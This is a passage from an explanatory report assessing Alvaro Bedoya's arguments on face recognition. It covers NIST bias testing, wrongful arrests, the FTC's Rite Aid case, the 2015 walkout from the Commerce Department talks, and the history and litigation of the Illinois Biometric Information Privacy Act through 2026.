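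Results for database searches vary widely by product. One algorithm on NIST's list falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as Eastern European women, though the test database also held over three times as many East Asian women. Another falsely matched no group more than three times as often as Eastern European women. In August 2026 the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first in NIST's test of searches through mugshots of 12 million people, and in the "top tier" for fairness on false matches.

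Brendan Klare, who led the 2012 study and is now chief scientist at a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice the gap between racial groups is about 1.5 to 1. He has a commercial interest, but NIST's figures have limits too. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race, so its results for people born in West Africa may not apply to African Americans, and mislabeled photos can look like false matches.

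On balance, NIST's tests support a different version of Bedoya's claim than the one he made. The 2012 study found that algorithms missed matches more often for some groups, but unequal rates of false matches turned out to be the larger and more lasting problem. His warning about young people has held up less well, since NIST now finds more false matches among the old and the very young. The critics are right about the best products, but a police department may not have one. In a presentation that tracked accuracy gains up to 2026, NIST's Patrick Grother listed the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

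### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after a false face recognition match, most of them of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail over an assault he did not commit. The photo used for the search was a grainy image of a hooded, partly covered face. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

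Nine cases are too few to give an error rate. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in their first five years of using it, and defendants do not always learn that software identified them, so the number of mistakes is unknown. The cases also don't show whether biased software or unequal policing is responsible, since both would produce mostly Black victims.

These cases are much stronger evidence against the FBI's assurance that a candidate is only a lead. The police were required, or at least had good reason, to look for other evidence, and made the arrests anyway. A better algorithm would have prevented some of the arrests, and an officer could have prevented Woodruff's by taking into account that she was eight months pregnant.

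### Rite Aid

Shops provide evidence that police records lack, because a shop that scans everyone who enters mostly scans people who are not on its watch list. Any match for one of those people is false. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used such a system in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting.

The FTC took action against Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition in December 2023, when Bedoya was a commissioner. According to *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), the company's system falsely tagged customers as shoplifters, particularly women and people of color. The agency alleged thousands of false matches. Employees confronted customers, ordered some to leave and searched an 11-year-old girl.

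According to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023), Rite Aid had installed the system disproportionately in neighborhoods where white people were not the largest group, and had not checked its accuracy or bias. The choice of stores would explain a larger number of false matches in those places, but not the FTC's further allegation that the false match *rate* was higher in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Poor photos and untrained staff also contributed, and because Rite Aid settled, no court tested how much of the difference came from the software.

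The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the data and any models or algorithms built from it, according to Morrison Foerster's *The FTC Brings Algorithmic Bias into Sharp Focus*, which calls the case the FTC's first over alleged algorithmic bias. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Companies Deploying Facial Recognition Continue to Be Watched* reports that Bedoya, in his own statement, urged legislators who wanted stronger protection from biometric surveillance to write it into law. He had asked Congress for much the same thing in 2017.

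Seven months before its case against Rite Aid, the FTC issued a policy statement warning businesses about collecting and using biometric information. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) treats the statement as a preview of the case. The ban on Rite Aid's use of facial recognition runs until at least December 2028, but it has little practical effect because the company closed its last stores in October 2025. The policy statement is not a law, and a later commission can drop it. It is uncertain whether the FTC still follows it.

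### What better software would change

Bedoya's warning about innocent suspects and his argument about unequal errors both weaken as the software improves, if police buy the better products and use decent photos. Even then, the total number of mistakes could rise, because accurate software encourages police to run more searches. His center's point about arrests weakens only in part, because flawless software would end false matches but police would still use it most on the groups they already arrest most.

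Bedoya's arguments about secrecy, consent and protest do not depend on error. A flawless system could identify every marcher in a crowd, which would give the student he told the committee about more reason to be afraid. Proof that the best algorithm is equally accurate across races would rebut his argument about bias, at least for that algorithm, but would barely weaken his case for requiring a warrant.

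## Whether companies must ask before scanning a face

The Fourth Amendment does not bind private companies. If a shop scans its customers' faces, the customers can sue only if a legislature has passed a law that lets them. Bedoya made this point in a 2015 article for Slate, which he wrote after giving up on talks to get companies to accept voluntary limits.

### The Commerce Department talks

In 2012 the Obama administration called for companies and privacy advocates to write codes of conduct together in talks hosted by the Commerce Department. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration began the talks on face recognition in February 2014. Bedoya said in CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* that participants spent about 40 hours in 11 meetings.

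At the last meeting before the walkout, in June 2015, the advocates proposed that companies should have to get people's permission before using face recognition to identify them, with some exceptions. Trade groups for tech companies, advertisers and retailers rejected the idea, as did the representatives of Facebook and Microsoft. (Microsoft later said it would support such a rule if that were the consensus.) The advocates then asked whether anyone would agree to a much narrower rule, requiring consent when a company wants to identify by name a person who is walking down a public street and has never heard of the company, and by Bedoya's account nobody in the room answered.

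On June 16 he and eight advocacy groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), withdrew. In a joint statement posted by EFF (2015), they complained that industry could not agree on "any concrete scenario" in which companies should have to ask before scanning a face.

Industry described the talks differently. Carl Szabo was policy counsel for NetChoice, a trade group whose members included Google and Facebook. He expected agreement on transparency, notice, data security and control over sharing face data with outsiders, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Groups Back Out of Federal Talks on Face Recognition*. Biometric Update's *Netchoice calls NTIA facial recognition meeting “extremely productive”* reported that NetChoice also warned against requiring people to get "express written consent from friends and family" before tagging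 them in personal albums.

Szabo's list supports the advocates' complaint because it leaves out consent to the scan itself. The family album example is a fair objection to a rule without exceptions, but the advocates had offered exceptions, and the example has little to do with scanning strangers on a street.

Bedoya blamed the trade associations. He argued that they become "no men" who oppose everything because they have no customers to lose and cater to whichever members want the weakest rules. Many of the companies they represented already asked permission before scanning faces. Microsoft's Xbox used face recognition only if the player opted in, and Google Plus left it off by default. Bedoya's theory explains NetChoice's position fairly well, but not why Facebook and Microsoft, which had their own representatives there, also said no.

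One of Bedoya's examples of good practice was Apple's iPhoto, which grouped similar faces and left the user to name them. But the user who agrees to this is often not the person in the photo, and much of the later litigation in Illinois depended on that difference.

The remaining participants finished a set of recommendations in June 2016. U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016) reports that Bedoya and seven groups responded that the recommendations were "not worthy of being described as 'best practices'". He had worried that a federal code might undercut the consent laws in Illinois and Texas, and by then he was telling people who wanted better privacy laws to go to their state capitols.

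### How the Illinois law works

The Illinois legislature passed BIPA unanimously in 2008, according to the ACLU of Illinois' *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* (2025). The ACLU of Illinois had pushed for the law after a company sold its customers' biometric data during bankruptcy.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10*, the law covers "a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". It does not cover photographs. It also does not apply to government agencies, so it would not have restricted the police searches of license photos that Bedoya opposed.

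Before a company collects any of these identifiers, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a written release. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/15* also requires the company to delete the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. The company needs consent to share the data, with a few exceptions such as warrants, and cannot sell it even with consent.

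Companies took notice because of the private right of action, which lets individuals sue. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20* lets a person recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if those are higher. The company may also have to pay the person's legal fees.

The Verge's *State Senator backs off attempt to gut Illinois privacy law* quotes Bedoya comparing face scanning to taking DNA from a glass. A bar owner may pick up a glass Bedoya has drunk from, he said, but the law "prevents you from pulling my DNA off it". The glass stands for the photo and the DNA for the face template, though BIPA does not cover actual DNA. A bar owner can photograph his customers and hang the pictures on the wall, but he needs their written release before he runs the pictures through software that measures their faces.

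### The 2016 amendment

By 2016 Facebook, Google and other companies were facing BIPA lawsuits over features that recognized people in uploaded photos. The companies argued that because the law exempts photographs, it also exempts templates computed from them. The law does exclude information "derived from" exempt items, but only from its definition of biometric information. It separately protects biometric identifiers, which include scans of face geometry. In May 2016 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit against Facebook.

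On May 26, just before the Memorial Day weekend, State Senator Terry Link, who had written BIPA, filed an amendment to an unrelated bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 6074* (2016) would have taken photo tagging out of the law in three steps:

1. A user uploads a picture of some friends. The amendment exempted "physical or digital photographs", so the picture itself was clearly outside the law.
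2. The software computes a template from each face. The amendment extended the "derived from" exclusion to biometric identifiers, so a template made from an exempt photo was exempt too.
3. A judge might still have said that the software had scanned someone's face. The amendment therefore defined a scan as the result of an "in-person process" in which a detector or electronic beam passes over part of the body. Nobody does that to a person in an uploaded photo.

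Another clause declared that these changes only restated existing law. Companies could have used it to argue that BIPA had never covered their templates and that the pending lawsuits should fail.

On May 27, Bedoya signed two letters against the amendment. In one, EFF (2016) pointed out that nearly all face, iris and retina systems start from a digital image, so the amendment would leave only fingerprints and voiceprints protected. In the other, Dixon (2016) of the World Privacy Forum wrote that the amendment would make BIPA "a meaningless statute". EFF's account was more accurate, because employees who scan a finger to clock in, and who later brought many of the BIPA suits, would have kept their rights.

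Link dropped the amendment before the weekend was over. EFF's *The Illinois Biometric Privacy Statute Survived a Recent Attack* attributes this to a "chorus of dissent" that included the state's attorney general. EFF's own letter probably had little effect on the decision, since it opens by thanking Link for dropping the amendment earlier that day.

### Facebook's part, and Washington's weaker law

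Nobody has shown that Facebook was behind Link's amendment. Chris Dore, a lawyer for the people suing the company, said it was, but he conceded to Roberts (2016), in *Tech Giants Allegedly Behind 11th Hour Push to Gut Face Recognition Law*, that his evidence was circumstantial. Facebook would neither confirm nor deny a role in the drafting, but said it appreciated Link's effort "to clarify the scope of the law he authored".

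Facebook spent more than $670,000 on lobbying state officials in 2016, up 64 percent from 2014, according to Biometric Update's *Facebook lobbying against facial recognition laws*. The figure covers all lobbying of state officials, so it does not show what Facebook asked for in Illinois. An unnamed source in the Illinois legislature said that CompTIA, a trade association, had led an attempt to change BIPA's definitions. CompTIA confirmed only that Facebook was a member.

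In 2017 Bedoya said that Facebook's approach was to deny that BIPA applied to it and, if that failed, to "try to change the law". He fairly described Facebook's defense in court. His claim about changing the law may well be true, but the public evidence did not fully support it.

He also called Washington State's new biometric law, at best, a watered-down version of the Illinois law, and here he was right. The Washington law excludes data generated from photographs, so it doesn't cover most face recognition, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Even so, according to one of the bill's sponsors, Facebook did not support the final version, while Microsoft, Amazon and Google did.

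### The 2018 amendment

The next attempt in Illinois, by State Senator Bill Cunningham, was broader. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 3053* (2018) excluded "data generated from physical or digital photographs", in almost the same words as the Washington law. A tagging template is data of this kind, so it would no longer have been a biometric identifier. It would not have been biometric information either, because the law defines that as information based on an identifier.

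Even if that exclusion had failed, companies could have turned to other exemptions. The amendment would have exempted any business that complied with an X-ray law, a medical-records law, and the Illinois data-breach law. A social network has no X-rays or patient files, so it could have claimed to comply with the first two automatically, leaving only the data-breach law, which does not require consent to a face scan. Companies would also have been exempt if they used the data only for purposes such as "identification", did not sell it, and had a plan for deleting it.

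Another exemption covered data that a company kept for less than 24 hours. It could have applied to a shop that checks each customer against a list of suspected shoplifters and then discards the scan, as EFF (2018) pointed out, but not to a service that stores templates for tagging.

Bedoya signed the World Privacy Forum's opposition letter (2018) as an individual, alongside 14 organizations. According to the letter, a company could escape BIPA by complying with the data-breach law alone. The proposed text joins that law to two others with "and", though the result might have been the same for a company like Facebook.

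*Biometrics bill faces tough hurdles* (Miller, 2018) excerpts a Verge article reporting that Facebook was quietly fighting BIPA in the statehouse. Facebook denied it. Either way, the timing was bad for SB 3053, because Mark Zuckerberg was testifying to Congress that week about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Cunningham's amendments never got out of the Senate's Committee on Assignments, and the bill died when the session ended in January 2019, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3053*.

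### The case against the law

Cunningham said he was trying to solve a constituent's problem, and his example is the best one the critics have. A nursing home in his district replaced its time cards with a fingerprint reader and did not know that it had to notify its employees. Each of its 200 workers scanned a finger four times a day, when arriving, leaving for lunch, coming back and going home. At $1,000 a scan, that came to $800,000 a day, though nobody in his account had lost money or had their fingerprints stolen.

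BIPA also kept some products and features out of Illinois. Nest sold a doorbell camera that could recognize visitors but did not offer the feature there. Google's art app, which matched selfies to faces in paintings, was not available either. Google could have asked its users to agree before they took the selfie, but a doorbell's owner cannot easily get a signed release from everyone who comes to the door.

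Critics also say that BIPA exaggerates the danger of theft. According to the law's findings, people can replace a stolen Social Security number but not a stolen face. Critics respond that a thief cannot easily turn a stolen face template back into a picture. This is a reasonable point about identity theft, although researchers have reconstructed recognizable faces from some templates. It is a much weaker answer to Bedoya, who worried mainly about secret identification, because a company can recognize someone by comparing the template with a new photo, without reconstructing the face.

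The letter Bedoya signed in 2018 said that companies had found consent "relatively easy" to get. For employers this is hard to dispute, because BIPA lets them make a signed release a condition of the job. One more form at hiring would have protected the nursing home. (It also means that workers have less choice than the law's defenders tend to suggest.)

A tagging service can ask its own users for consent, but it has no practical way to ask everyone who appears in the background of their photos. The software also generally has to scan a face in an uploaded photo to find out whether that person has agreed to face recognition. The letter did not address the difficulty of getting consent from strangers. This may not be a problem for Bedoya's side, since they wanted the law to make it hard to scan strangers.

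Supporters of private lawsuits argue that a right goes unenforced if people can't sue over it. In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the consent law. Facebook began enrolling users in face recognition in 2011, and people in Illinois sued in 2015, but Texas did not sue until 2022. The company then paid Texas $1.4 billion, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois. Public enforcement can work, but it depends on having an attorney general who wants to bring the case.

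### What the courts did with it

In January 2019, in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, the Illinois Supreme Court reversed a 2017 appeals court ruling that people could not sue without showing actual harm. An amusement park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without telling his mother or getting her consent. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, the court held that a violation of his rights under the law was enough to sue. Both sides could find support in the ruling. People rarely learn what has happened to their biometric data, so requiring proof of harm would have ended most cases. The ruling also made it certain that a business could owe large sums for a missing consent form.

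Facebook agreed to pay $550 million in January 2020, then raised the amount to $650 million after the judge thought it was too little. The company had added a more explicit consent provision in early 2018, while the suit was pending. In November 2021, it announced it would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion templates. Facebook cited uncertainty about regulation more generally, so the shutdown can't be attributed to BIPA alone. Still, the lawsuit got far more out of the company than 16 months of talks in Washington had.

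The critics' fears came closest to coming true in February 2023, in a case about fingerprint scans at the hamburger chain White Castle. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a company violates BIPA every time it scans someone without consent, not just the first time. By the same calculation as the nursing home's, White Castle potentially owed $17 billion. The court acknowledged that awards could be ruinous but left the problem to the legislature, according to Wyrick Robbins' *Illinois Adopts Business-Favorable Amendment to Biometric Information Privacy Act*.

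White Castle settled for $9.4 million, the Lincoln Daily News reported, or roughly $1,000 for each of about 9,500 workers before legal fees. The company was never likely to pay the far larger damages it had faced, but the threat of them gave plaintiffs a great deal of leverage. It would have put more pressure on a small employer with less money for lawyers.

Legislators took more than a year to agree on a fix. Business groups opposed a 2023 proposal to count violations per person because it would also have raised the penalties by half, according to Capitol Fax's *Dems’ BIPA change assailed by business groups* (2023). The version that became law in August 2024 kept the old penalties. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits one violation. The nursing home would owe about $200,000 in total for collecting its workers' fingerprints,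 instead of $800,000 a day. The amendment also allows electronic signatures, which makes consent easier still. Cunningham, whose 2018 bill would have exempted most of these employers, argued for the amendment in the Senate, Capitol News Illinois reported.

### The law since the 2024 amendment

New filings fell in 2025. The lower damages probably explain much of the drop, though by then many employers had also settled or started using consent forms. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled that the limit also applies to cases that were pending when it passed, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reported that experts expected the ruling to reduce settlements. Illinois's own courts do not have to follow the ruling.

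The limit gives much less protection to a company with millions of users. Apple faces a class action over face scans in its Photos app, the successor to the iPhoto that Bedoya had praised. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that by early August 2026 the Seventh Circuit had turned down Apple's appeal against letting the case proceed as a class action, and that the claim could be worth up to $32.5 billion. That equals $5,000 each for 6.5 million people, or about half the population of Illinois. The limit has therefore largely resolved the critics' complaint about damages out of proportion to harm for a nursing home, but not for Apple.

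The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against Samsung by its phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, as Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reported. Companies may be able to avoid BIPA by keeping face templates on the user's own device, where the company cannot access them.

Some legislators want to go further than the 2024 amendment. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3122*, a bill from February 2026, would give companies 30 days to correct a violation and exempt employers whose union contracts set different rules for biometric data. *HB3667*, from the same two-year session, would exempt time clocks and locks that convert a fingerprint or face into "a mathematical representation", as practically all of them do. It would also repeal the right to sue. Companies would still have to ask before scanning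 a face, but BIPA does not give any public agency the job of enforcing that requirement.
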